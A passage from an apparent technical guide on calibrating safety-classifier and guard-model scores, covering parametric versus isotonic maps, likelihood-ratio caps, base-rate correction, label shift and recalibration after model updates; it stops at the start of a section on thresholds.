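Platt scaling never returns exactly 0 or 1 for a finite score, and it continues its trend beyond the data. It can do so because it assumes a shape. Suppose harmful scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu_1$, harmless scores with mean $\mu_0$, and both have variance $v$. The log-likelihood ratio is the difference between the two log densities:

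$$\ell(s)=\frac{(s-\mu_0)^2-(s-\mu_1)^2}{2v}=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{v}\left(s-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}\right).$$

The $s^2$ terms cancel and leave a straight line, whose slope and offset are the two parameters Platt scaling fits. The plentiful scores in the middle determine the line, and the line determines the probabilities in the tails. If the assumption holds, a few thousand items are enough to calibrate scores that the set barely contains, but you can't tell from the fitted line whether it holds.

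When the variances differ, the $s^2$ terms no longer cancel, and the map becomes quadratic:

$$\ell(s)=\frac12\ln\frac{v_0}{v_1}+\frac{(s-\mu_0)^2}{2v_0}-\frac{(s-\mu_1)^2}{2v_1}.$$

Every parabola turns back somewhere. If harmless scores vary more, the curve peaks at

$$s^*=\frac{\mu_1v_0-\mu_0v_1}{v_0-v_1}$$

and falls beyond it. In the earlier example of a reversal, with means of 3 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the peak is at a score of 4. At a score of 8 the log-likelihood ratio is −3.8, so on evenly balanced traffic the map would give a prompt with that score a 2% chance of harm. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 the peak is at 17.3, which may be beyond any score the filter sees.

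A parametric model can break the monotonicity assumption even where nothing in the data suggests it should. Before using a quadratic map, an operator should compute the turning point and hold the curve flat beyond it. Quadratic scaling, which fits the map's three coefficients directly, needs the same precaution. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of calibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) trace quadratic scaling to normal distributions with different variances.

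### The 2014 comparison on speaker scores

Brümmer, Swart and van Leeuwen (2014), in *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition*, compared PAV with several parametric maps using one system from NIST's 2012 evaluation. They fitted the maps on about 42 million scores from male speakers in the 2004 to 2010 evaluations. Only about 29,000 of these scores (0.07%) came from true matches. They tested the maps on about 9 million trials from 2012, of which 0.1% were true matches.

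They judged each map over a range of assumed base rates $\pi$. At each base rate, they accepted a pair if its log-likelihood ratio exceeded $-\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, which is the right threshold for calibrated ratios when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. They then compared the loss from the errors with the lowest loss that any threshold could have achieved on the test scores. The plots cover only base rates at which the best threshold met the rule of 30.

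| Map | Fitted parameters | Result on new trials |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions with one shared variance | 3 | Good only near the base rate emphasised in training |
| Logistic regression (slope and offset) | 2 | Similar, but less sensitive to the choice at high base rates |
| PAV | No fixed number | Very good except at the lowest base rates |
| Normal distributions with separate variances | 4 | Better than Student's t at the lowest base rates |
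| Student's t distributions | 6 | Worst of the three curved models at the lowest base rates |
| Normal-inverse-Gaussian distributions | 8 | Best of the three curved models |

To fit the two linear maps, Brümmer and colleagues had to choose a total weight for true matches, and they tried 0.0007 (the actual share), 0.5 and 0.92. Each weight gave good calibration at base rates close to it and worse calibration elsewhere, because one straight line could not follow the true curve over the whole range. PAV and the curved models did not need this weighting.

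PAV was optimal at every base rate on its own training scores, as the theorem guarantees, but it fell short at the lowest base rates on the new trials. Brümmer and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the training data may have contained too few false alarms to determine such a flexible map. They also note that the score distributions shifted slightly between training and test data, which makes all these differences harder to explain.

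Filters for rare harm work in this region, where the threshold on the log-likelihood ratio is high (6.9 at a base rate of 0.001). The speaker experiment had about 1,400 times as many scores as an operator with 30,000 harmless calibration items, so PAV should run into difficulty at much less extreme thresholds for that operator than in the experiment.

More data can push that point further out. In *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, Brümmer and Doddington (2013) fitted linear maps for men and women on about 120 million scores from the same system. They tested the maps on about 80 million trials at likelihood-ratio thresholds of 99 and 999, which correspond to base rates of 0.01 and 0.001. In a footnote, they report that PAV, fitted on the same data and interpolated, did about as well as the best linear maps. This is a strong result for PAV, because they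 chose the best linear maps from many weightings by their test results. But they give no figures for PAV, and few safety teams will have 120 million labelled scores.

### Why Student's t did worse than the normal distribution

A Student's t distribution has a third parameter, its degrees of freedom, which controls how thick its tails are. It should therefore fit extreme scores at least as well as a normal distribution, but Brümmer and colleagues suggest that its symmetry prevents this. If scores are skewed, with a longer tail on one side, a t distribution can fit the long tail only by thickening both, which overestimates the short one. A normal distribution can't describe either tail accurately, so its fit depends mostly on the bulk of the scores. The normal-inverse-Gaussian distribution has separate parameters for skewness and tail weight, so it can fit two different tails.

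This explanation is speculative, as they acknowledge, but there is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about t distributions. Their tails shrink as a power of the distance from the centre, so if both classes have the same scale and degrees of freedom, the ratio of their densities approaches 1 far from the centre. With three degrees of freedom, a scale of 1 and centres at 3 and 0, the log-likelihood ratio peaks at 3.1 near a score of 3.8 and falls to 0.6 at a score of 20. A t model therefore treats an extremely high score as an outlier that either class could have produced.

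The tails of a normal-inverse-Gaussian distribution shrink almost exponentially, so the log-likelihood ratio is close to a straight line at extreme scores. At the high end, this line slopes upward if the harmless tail shrinks faster than the harmful one, which an operator can check from the fitted parameters. Brümmer and colleagues still hesitated to recommend the model before it was tested on other datasets. The model requires Bessel functions, which can be slow to compute, and their first optimisation method got stuck before reaching the best fit.

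### Artificial labels at the ends

The simplest way to remove the zeros and ones is to add two artificial items to the calibration set, a harmful one below all the real scores and a harmless one above them. In the twelve-prompt example, the list of labels becomes 1, then the twelve original labels, then 0. PAV pools the artificial harmful item with prompts 1 to 5, and the artificial harmless item with prompts 8 to 12.

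Speaker recognition software uses a gentler version. By default, the toolkit Hyperion and the R function *R/opt.llr.R* (2023) both add one item of each label at each end of the score range. This follows Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability as if one extra success and one extra failure had occurred. The added items keep the end blocks separate from their neighbours.

| Method | Prompts 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | 11–12 |
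|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PAV | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| One artificial item at each end | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One of each label at each end | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

With Laplace's rule, a run of $k$ harmful items at the top gets a probability of $(k+1)/(k+2)$, so longer runs get probabilities closer to 1. In a set with 600 harmful and 30,000 harmless items, a top run of 20 gets odds of 21 to 1, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,050. A run of two gets a ratio of only 150.

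The number of artificial items is a matter of judgement. In the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.isotonic_regression* module, users choose how many misleading points to add, and the default is none. Vovk and Petej regard modifications that rule out 0 and 1 as "somewhat arbitrary". The number matters less as the end blocks grow, so an operator can check whether any decisions change between one item and three.

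Other methods have a similar effect without adding items. *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (2019) adds a constant to the lowest item's label and subtracts it from the highest item's label. In the twelve-prompt example, a constant of 0.5 also gives 1/4 and 3/4. *Bayesian non-parametric ordinal regression under a monotonicity constraint* (2020) changes the prior near one end so that the estimate there depends on neighbouring levels.

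### Limits on the likelihood ratio

An operator can also cap the ratio at the most extreme value the data can support, as forensic scientists do to avoid overstating evidence. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms* package computes upper and lower bounds from labelled data. By default, it first adds one misleading item to each class.

A short calculation shows how large an upper bound can be. Suppose misses and false alarms cost the same, and a filter flags prompts whose likelihood ratio exceeds $t$. That threshold is right for traffic in which harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by $t$ to 1. Flagging then does better than passing everything only if

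$$t<\frac{\text{share of harmful items flagged}}{\text{share of harmless items flagged}}.$$

With $N$ harmless items and one added false alarm, the denominator is at least $1/(N+1)$, so $t$ cannot exceed $N+1$. With 30,000 harmless items, the data can't support a likelihood ratio above about 30,000, or about 9,000 if the filter catches only 30% of harmful items at that threshold. In traffic with one harmful prompt in a thousand, a ratio of 9,000 means a 90% chance that a flagged prompt is harmful, and 30,000 means 97%. An operator who wants to block automatically only above 99% needs more than 30,000 harmless examples.

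A cap leaves the rest of the map unchanged but gives the highest scores the same calibrated value, so reviewers need the stored raw scores to rank the most suspicious prompts.

### Venn–Abers prediction

A Venn–Abers predictor measures how much one more label could change the answer. For each new prompt, it adds the prompt to the calibration set as harmless, runs PAV, and records the prompt's probability as $p_0$. It then repeats this with the prompt labelled harmful to get $p_1$. Vovk and Petej combine the two into

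$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}.$$

This value minimises the worst-case extra log loss from not knowing which of the two labels is right. It is never exactly 0 or 1, because $p_0$ comes from a block with at least one harmless item and $p_1$ from a block with at least one harmful item.

Suppose a new prompt scores above all twelve in the example. If it is labeled harmless, PAV pools it with prompts 11 and 12, so $p_0=2/3$. If it is labeled harmful, $p_1=1$. The combined probability is $1/(1/3+1)=3/4$, the same as from Laplace's rule. The two methods agree for any prompt above a top run of harmful items, provided that the end block stays separate from the one below it. The gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ gives information that a single probability lacks. The gap is 1/3 here, but it would be 1/100 above a run of 99 harmful items. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats a wide gap as a sign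 that isotonic regression is overfitting at that point.

*Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the gap closes as the calibration set grows. This holds for typical prompts, but a prompt that scores higher than every calibration example always has $p_1=1$. If the true risk there is 0.5, the gap may remain no matter how large the set is.

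If all items come independently from the same source, the method guarantees only that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, without identifying which. When the gap between them is wide, this is little help in choosing between blocking and review, though a wide gap is a sensible reason to send the prompt to a reviewer. Running PAV twice for every prompt would be slow, but *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) provides efficient versions.

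### Centred isotonic regression

Centred isotonic regression replaces PAV's steps with sloping lines. It places each block's probability at the block's average score and joins these points with straight lines. The map then rises all the way from the first point to the last, so two prompts that PAV put in the same block usually get different probabilities.

The smoother curve changes little at the extremes. In the twelve-prompt example, its last point still has a probability of 1, and the curve stays flat from there. Prompt 11 now gets slightly less than 1 because it lies to the left of its block's centre, but prompt 12 and any higher score still get exactly 1. Berta and colleagues note in *CalArena* that flat regions can remain at the boundaries. An operator who wants the smoother curve should therefore add artificial labels as well.

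### PAV in the middle and a fitted curve in the tail

Another option is to use PAV where both classes have many examples and a parametric curve at more extreme scores. Brümmer and Doddington cite earlier work by Doddington in which fitting logistic regression only to scores above a suitable threshold helped applications that could tolerate few false alarms. The line no longer had to fit the low scores, so it could follow the high ones more closely. Brümmer and Doddington achieved a similar effect by replacing the log loss with scoring rules that put more weight on high thresholds. They warn that the advantage may not hold for small calibration sets.

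Extreme-value theory offers a more principled model of the tail. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high cutoff $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Its simplest case is the exponential distribution, whose only parameter is the average excess. Let $\lambda_1$ be the share of harmful items above the cutoff and $m_1$ their average excess, with $\lambda_0$ and $m_0$ for harmless items. Above the cutoff, the log-likelihood ratio is

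$$\ell(s)=\ln\frac{\lambda_1/m_1}{\lambda_0/m_0}+\left(\frac1{m_0}-\frac1{m_1}\right)(s-u).$$

This is again a straight line, and it rises as long as harmful items exceed the cutoff by more on average than harmless ones do. Suppose 400 of 600 harmful items lie above the cutoff by an average of 3 points, and 60 of 30,000 harmless items lie above it by an average of 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then 4.7 at the cutoff and reaches 6.9 at 3.3 points above it. Only about two harmless calibration items would lie beyond that point, so PAV would have very little harmless data there, while the fitted line uses all 60 harmless items above the cutoff.

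The line becomes unreliable further out. At 10 points above the cutoff it gives a likelihood ratio of about 87,000, nearly three times what 30,000 harmless items can support. The average excess of 60 items has a standard error of about 13%, and the ratio changes by a factor of 11 between one standard error below that average and one above. A fitted tail therefore still needs a cap. The operator should also check where the line meets PAV's output, because the line can start below PAV's last value. Raising the start of the line to that value keeps the map from decreasing.

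Some forensic scientists prefer a parametric model for the whole range. Morrison (2021), in *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics*, argues for calibrating with a model with few parameters, and criticises PAV-based measures of calibration for overfitting the validation data. *Bi-Gaussianized calibration* instead reshapes the scores so that their log-likelihood ratios approach two normal distributions with equal variance $v$. For these ratios to be calibrated, the straight-line formula must have a slope of 1 and no offset, so the means must be $v/2$ and $-v/2$. In tests on synthetic and real data, the method gave better calibration than logistic regression and showed advantages over PAV.

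### Do guard scores suit a parametric tail?

None of the comparisons above used scores from a guard model, and *CalArena* leaves language models for future work. There are reasons to expect guard scores to be harder to model than speaker scores.

Saturated scores are one obstacle, because a smooth tail can't fit a spike at the top of the scale. Storing the log-odds helps only if rounding caused the spike.

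Guard scores also come from several kinds of harmful and harmless text, which may have different tails. Suppose ordinary harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0, harmful prompts have mean 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. One harmless prompt in a thousand is a look-alike, such as a question from a security course, and its score follows the same distribution as those of harmful prompts. The true likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless can then never exceed 1,000, because at every score the density for harmless prompts is at least a thousandth of the density for harmful ones. The look-alikes are too few to change a straight-line fit much, so its estimate keeps rising past that limit. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the fit puts the chance of harm at a score of 5 above 99%, when the true chance is about 50%.

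PAV can represent such a plateau, which is an argument for its flat ends. But it needs enough look-alikes to estimate the plateau's height. A set of 30,000 harmless items would contain about 30 look-alikes, just enough by the rule of 30. Even then, PAV would tend to overstate the risk at the highest scores.

Attackers create a similar limit on how low the likelihood ratio can go. If 1% of harmful prompts are disguised so well that they score like ordinary harmless ones, the ratio can't fall below about 0.01. In the same example, a straight-line fit puts it near 0.000006 at a score of −1. PAV would return exactly 0 if the calibration set contained no disguised prompts, and artificial labels would only partly correct this. Disguised prompts found by red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) can show that the limit exists, but estimating it also requires knowing how common such prompts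 are in live traffic.

An operator can compare the options on the classifier's own scores. The comparison should use only items above a cutoff chosen in advance, because the many easy items below it would hide any difference. With 60 harmless items above the cutoff, half can go to fitting and half to testing. If a fitted tail has a clearly lower log loss on the test half than PAV with artificial labels, the fitted tail is worth using up to the cap. If the difference is too small to be clear, PAV with artificial labels and a cap is safer, because it doesn't extend a trend beyond the data.

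## Adjusting to live traffic: base rates, new models and attacks

Random sampling finds few harmful examples, so operators often calibrate on a set in which about half the items are harmful. PAV sets each block's probability to the share of harmful items in it, so its average output over the calibration set equals that set's base rate, which is 50% in the twelve-prompt example. Suppose the harmful and harmless prompts in that example are each typical of their kind in live traffic, but only 1% of live traffic is harmful. The map gives harmless prompts an average probability of 0.31, so its average output on live traffic is also about 31%, roughly thirty times the true rate.

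### The log-likelihood-ratio version of PAV

Brümmer and du Preez correct this by splitting calibration into two steps. PAV supplies log-likelihood ratios, which don't depend on the base rate, and Bayes' rule then turns them into probabilities for whatever traffic the filter handles. The operator:

1. runs PAV as usual and converts each probability $p_i$ to log-odds;
2. subtracts the log-odds of the calibration set's base rate, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, and stores the result $\ell_i$;
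3. adds the log-odds of the live base rate, $\pi_{\text{live}}$, and converts back to a probability.

$$\ell_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{cal}}}{1-\pi_{\text{cal}}},\qquad \ln\frac{p_i^{\text{live}}}{1-p_i^{\text{live}}}=\ell_i+\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{live}}}{1-\pi_{\text{live}}}$$

If the base rate changes later, only the third step changes. If the calibration items have sampling weights, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the weighted share of harmful items.

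In the twelve-prompt example, the log-odds of the base rate are 0 in the calibration set and −4.60 in traffic with a 1% base rate. The last column repeats the calculation after adding one artificial item of each label at each end.

| Prompts | PAV probability | Log-likelihood ratio | At 1% harmful | At 1%, with artificial items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | −∞ | 0 | 0.0034 |
| 3–5 | 1/3 | −0.69 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
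| 6–7 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 8–10 | 2/3 | 0.69 | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| 11–12 | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 0.029 |

The end blocks stay at 0 and 1 after the base-rate correction, since no base rate can offset an infinite ratio. With the artificial items, the top block falls from 100% to 3%, because its two harmful prompts are very weak evidence against odds of 99 to 1. An operator should therefore deal with the end blocks before correcting for the base rate.

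Brümmer and du Preez prove that, on the fitted data, these log-likelihood ratios are the best non-decreasing assignment under every regular proper scoring rule and at any base rate between 0 and 1. This is less obvious than it looks. Judging a map for 1% traffic means giving the harmful items 1% of the total weight and the harmless ones 99%, and PAV might have formed different blocks with those weights. But if each harmful item has weight $v_1$ and each harmless one $v_2$, a run with $m$ harmful and $n$ harmless items has log-odds of

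$$\ln\frac{m}{n}+\ln\frac{v_1}{v_2}.$$

The weights add the same constant to every run's log-odds, so the same neighbours are out of order and PAV forms the same blocks. For prompts 8 to 10, the weighted share is $2(0.01)/(2(0.01)+0.99)=0.0198$, as in the table.

The correction also works when the base rate rises. In a moderation example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), new adversarial content raises the unsafe rate to 35%, and an unchanged model understates the risk until the operator shifts its log-odds upwards.

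### What has to stay the same

The correction is right only if the distribution of scores within each class, harmful and harmless, is the same as before. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, call this label shift, where the share of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Their example is a disease that becomes more common without changing its symptoms. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that, under label shift, correcting binned probabilities with a good estimate of the change in class shares gives predictions that approach calibration on the new data as the samples grow.

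New harms and new users both break the condition. Suppose that 60% of harmful prompts and 0.5% of harmless ones score high in the calibration set, and that live traffic stays 1% harmful. Then a new type of harm appears and makes up half of all harmful prompts, but only 10% of those new prompts score high. Or the service attracts security professionals, whose legitimate questions raise the share of harmless prompts that score high to 2%.

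| Traffic | Harmful prompts scoring high | Harmless prompts scoring high | True risk, high score | True risk, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in calibration | 60% | 0.5% | 55% | 0.40% |
| New type of harm | 35% | 0.5% | 41% | 0.66% |
| New users | 60% | 2% | 23% | 0.41% |

The base rate is the same in all three rows, so the correction changes nothing. The filter still assigns a 55% risk to high scores, and only new labels can reveal the error.

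The correction can also make calibration worse. Suppose 1% of traffic scores high and half of it is harmful, while 0.5% of the remaining traffic is harmful. A news event then raises the share of traffic that scores high to 5%, but the risk at each score stays the same. The base rate has tripled, from 1% to 3%, and the correction would raise the predicted risk for high scores from 50% to 75%, although the true risk is still 50%.

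Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, base the choice between these assumptions on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. If the label shapes the text, as a disease causes symptoms, the score distributions within each class should be stable. If the text determines the label, as when readers judge a comment toxic, the risk at each score may be stable instead, although this can fail when different kinds of text share a score. Harmful prompts fit both descriptions, since a user's aim shapes the prompt and a rater then applies a policy to the text. The correction suits a move from a benchmark balanced by label to live traffic. For month-to-month changes in the same traffic, using a fresh labelled sample is safer than relying on either assumption.

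### Estimating the live base rate

The simplest estimate of the base rate is the share of harmful items in a random sample of live traffic. If harm is rare and the sample contains $k$ harmful items, the standard error of the base rate's log-odds is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Any error in the base rate's log-odds shifts every prompt's log-odds by the same amount. The table shows the effect on a prompt with a likelihood ratio of 99, whose probability of harm is 50% when the base rate is 1%.

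| Prompts labelled | Harmful | 95% interval for the base rate | Resulting probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5–1.8% | 32–65% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.7–1.4% | 40–59% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% | 45–55% |

Labelling mistakes add an error that a larger sample doesn't reduce. With the error rates from the earlier labelling example (1% for harmless items and 5% for harmful ones), a true base rate of 1% appears as 1.9%.

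Sampling by score can estimate the base rate more precisely with the same number of labels. Neyman allocation, which Wu and Resnick recommend as one option, labels more items from score bands that are large or have mixed labels. In the traffic above, before the news event, it would put 67 of 1,000 labels in the high-scoring 1%, and the standard error of the base rate would fall from 0.31 to 0.24 percentage points. The gain is modest because half of the harmful prompts have low scores and are spread among many other prompts. The operator must weight each band by its share of traffic when computing the base rate.

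An operator who worries more about understating risk than overstating it can use an upper limit instead of the best estimate. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) combines classifier scores with a small labelled subset to calculate an upper limit on the share of violating posts, with at most a 2.5% chance that the true share is higher.

Some methods estimate the new base rate without new labels. One starts with a guess at the base rate, uses it to turn the log-likelihood ratios of live prompts into probabilities, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Alexandari and colleagues found this method hard to beat when the classifier's probabilities were well calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must also be reasonably accurate. Plain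 PAV can give its top block an infinite ratio. The method then treats every live prompt in that block as certainly harmful, so its estimate can never fall below the block's share of traffic.

Another method estimates the base rate from the share of traffic that the filter flags, but it is fragile when harm is rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones, and the true base rate is 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate drifts to 1.2% without anyone noticing, the filter flags 1.29% of traffic and the method gives a base rate of 0.32%, more than three times the true rate.

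Wu and Resnick show how much the choice of assumption can matter. They used Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, to estimate the weekly share of toxic comments on news stories on three platforms in 2022. To calibrate it, they had five crowdworkers label each of about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. The raw scores overstated toxicity on all three platforms, and the calibration curves differed, with a comment scoring 0.5 more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter. They estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit for the year.

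The researchers made each weekly estimate twice, once assuming a stable risk at each score and once assuming stable score distributions within each class. The two sets of estimates differed by far more than the sampling error, and towards the end of the year, toxicity was higher on Reddit in one set and higher on Twitter in the other. In simulations, the damage from a wrong assumption depended on the classifier's quality. When the true share of positives rose from 20% to 60% and the score distributions within each class stayed stable, wrongly assuming a stable risk at each score produced an estimate of 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one.

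### How guard models fare on unfamiliar data

Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested the calibration of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found that it varied with the data. WildGuard's ECE on ordinary prompts ranged from 4.4% on one benchmark to 33.8% on another. Base rates may explain part of this range, because 13% of the prompts are harmful in ToxicChat and all of them are in two other benchmarks. If every prompt is harmful, the correct probability is 1 at every score, so a guard that confidently flags everything looks perfectly calibrated.

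In the three Llama-Guard models whose errors Liu and colleagues broke down, the overconfidence described earlier was mostly in "safe" verdicts. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the original Llama-Guard missed 61% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged only 2.4% of harmless ones. Llama-Guard3 missed 35% and wrongly flagged 4.4%.

Jailbreaks usually made calibration worse. WildGuard's ECE rose from 6.3% on HarmBench's plain harmful prompts to 34.9% on its jailbreak prompts, and Llama-Guard3's rose from 8.8% to 46.2%. ECE barely changed for the original Llama-Guard, which was already at 68.1%, and fell for the two Aegis guards. Longer jailbreak prompts did not have consistently higher ECE, so length alone doesn't explain the worse calibration.

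The differences between chatbots in Llama-Guard2's results, described earlier, may be partly due to chance, because each of the ten groups had only 33 to 69 responses. All nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's responses, because most of the attacks failed and the refusals were easy to classify.

In a smaller test, they replaced chatbot responses with a blank space and asked the guards to judge the response. Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless prompts but only 16% after harmful ones. If users start sending more harmful prompts and the chatbot refuses them, harmless responses will therefore tend to get higher harm scores, and the condition for the base-rate correction fails.

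Liu and colleagues tried three ways to recalibrate the guards:

- Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and then applied everywhere else.
- Contextual calibration, which measures a guard's leaning on a blank input and removes it from every prediction.
- Batch calibration, which removes the average leaning over a batch of unlabelled items.

The table averages their results over the guards.

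| ECE (%) | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 21.1 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary responses | 21.3 | 19.8 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 50.8 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 54.2 |
| Jailbreak responses | 20.3 | 18.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 |

None of these methods came close to solving the problem. Contextual calibration gave the lowest ECE on ordinary prompts for four of the six guards, but it raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. For Llama-Guard, temperature scaling worked better with labels from the benchmark being tested. A temperature fitted on 100 WildGuardMix examples reduced its ECE on that benchmark's prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while one fitted on XSTest reduced it to 26.0%.

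Contextual and batch calibration both add a constant to the log-odds, as the base-rate correction does, but they choose it without knowing the base rate. Batch calibration in effect treats the batch as balanced, so it would be a poor choice for traffic in which harm is rare. If a guard's average probability of harm over live traffic is 2%, batch calibration adds 3.9 to every prompt's log-odds, and a prompt scored at 2% rises to 50%.

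Liu and colleagues did not test isotonic regression. They expected labelled validation data to be unavailable in many deployments, so temperature scaling was the only method they tried that needs it. There is weak evidence against isotonic regression from another study. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compared it with temperature scaling under four altered conditions in a single unnamed dataset. Isotonic regression made the Brier score worse in three of the conditions, while temperature scaling improved it slightly in all four.

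### Attacks that change the order of scores

Recalibration can help when an attack lowers all harmful scores while leaving them above the harmless ones, but not when disguised harmful prompts score below ordinary harmless ones. If every harmful prompt in a labelled batch of such traffic scores below every harmless one, PAV pools the whole batch into a single block and assigns every prompt the batch's base rate. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that when inputs changed but kept their meaning, thresholds usually failed before ranking did. However, they point out that no non-decreasing map can repair a ranking that has vanished or reversed.

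Refitting on a mixture of attacks and normal traffic also raises the probability at low scores, where most harmless prompts are. Separating the disguised prompts from harmless prompts with similar scores requires a retrained classifier or another source of information. The chatbot's response is one possible source. For the six guards that judge both prompts and responses, the average ECE in the jailbreak test was 51% on prompts and 20% on responses.

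### When the protected model changes

A probe reads the activations of the chatbot it protects, so updating the chatbot changes the probe's scores even if the probe stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on public language models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed when they replaced the model with its successor.

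In 10 of 18 tests the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B replaced a base version. The area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, so checking the ranking would not have revealed the problem. Between two releases of the instruction-following Mistral model, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%. Most of the large rises came from replacing base models with instruction-following ones, which few operators do while a filter is in use. But two of the four updates between instruction-following releases also changed the false-alarm rate by more than a factor of two.

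In nine tests, Shire and Kim reset the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts scored with the new model. This brought false alarms back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target and needed no new labels. Using unlabelled live traffic instead was risky. When the harmful share of that traffic rose from 1% to 5% between the old and new samples, the reset threshold was far too high, and the probes caught only 21–32% of harmful prompts.

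A new threshold corrects only one point on the score scale, but fitting a PAV map requires labelled items across the whole scale, including harmful ones. The operator can get these by running the stored calibration set through the new model, since the labels describe the prompts and are still valid. Wu and Resnick did something similar after noticing in May 2022 that Perspective API had begun giving many comments much lower scores. They scored their labelled comments again and fitted a second calibration curve.

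*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) goes further and recommends retraining safety classifiers at every model update, because simulated shifts of only 1–2% in a model's internal representations made the classifiers fail. But Shire and Kim found that the probes kept nearly all their ranking ability after real updates. Refitting the map will often be enough, and developers can put off retraining until there is evidence that the ranking has worsened.

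### Signs of drift and when to refit

Some changes come without an announcement, so an operator needs regular checks. Three are cheap:

- Score a fixed set of stored prompts every day. If the scores move, the classifier or the model it reads has changed.
- Track the share of live traffic in each score band. A change may come from new users, new harms or a new base rate, and labels are needed to tell which.
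- Label a random sample every month and compare the number of harmful items with the sum of the stated probabilities. If the probabilities of 2,000 prompts add up to 20 and raters find 35 harmful ones, the gap is more than three standard errors.

Counting how many of the stored harmless prompts score above the threshold is a good way to detect harmful changes in the false-alarm rate. In Shire and Kim's tests across many layers of the models, this count detected 94% of the harmful changes and flagged 11% of the harmless ones. A general statistical test for any change in the scores detected 97% of the harmful changes but also flagged almost half of the harmless ones.

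Overall figures can miss a change confined to one topic, so *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, also monitors particular kinds of harm, such as coded language and abuse aimed at identity groups. It also tracks signs that the model is uncertain or missing harmful items. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may not keep its false-alarm rate on real users' messages, so stored prompts should come from live traffic.

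If the monthly sample shows a gap, the operator should compare predicted and observed risk in each score band. If the log-odds are off by about the same amount in every band, updating the base rate is enough. Otherwise, the operator needs to refit the calibration map. Each band needs about 30 harmful items for this comparison, so the sample has to include extra high-scoring prompts. The Hitchhiker's Guide cites a finding that 50 labelled examples from the new data can recover most of the lost calibration. But in traffic that is 1% harmful, a random sample of 50 would contain no harmful prompts 61% of the time.

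After a known change, waiting for a warning sign makes little sense. The safest rule is to treat the old map as invalid whenever the classifier, the policy or the protected model changes, and to refit it before the new version goes live. The work depends on what changed:

| Change | Still usable | To redo |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | Log-likelihood ratios | Base-rate term |
| Classifier, its instructions or its number format | Items and labels | Scores and map |
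| Protected model, read by a probe | Items and labels | Scores and map |
| Protected model, whose responses a guard judges | Prompts | Responses, labels, scores and map |
| Policy | Items and scores | Labels and map |
| New type of harm or new users | Items that still resemble the traffic | New labelled items and map |

A guard that reads only users' prompts gives each prompt the same score after the protected model changes. The operator should still check the map against a fresh labelled sample, because a more capable chatbot may attract different users and requests. The operator can keep the map if it still fits the sample. Every refitted map needs a new test for reversals and new thresholds.

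## Setting thresholds and deciding what goes to review

With a calibrated probability of harm, an operator can work out a threshold from the relative severity of false alarms and missed harms. Some operators start instead from a limit on false alarms or from the number of items their reviewers can handle. PAV's flat blocks complicate all three approaches.

### The cost rule

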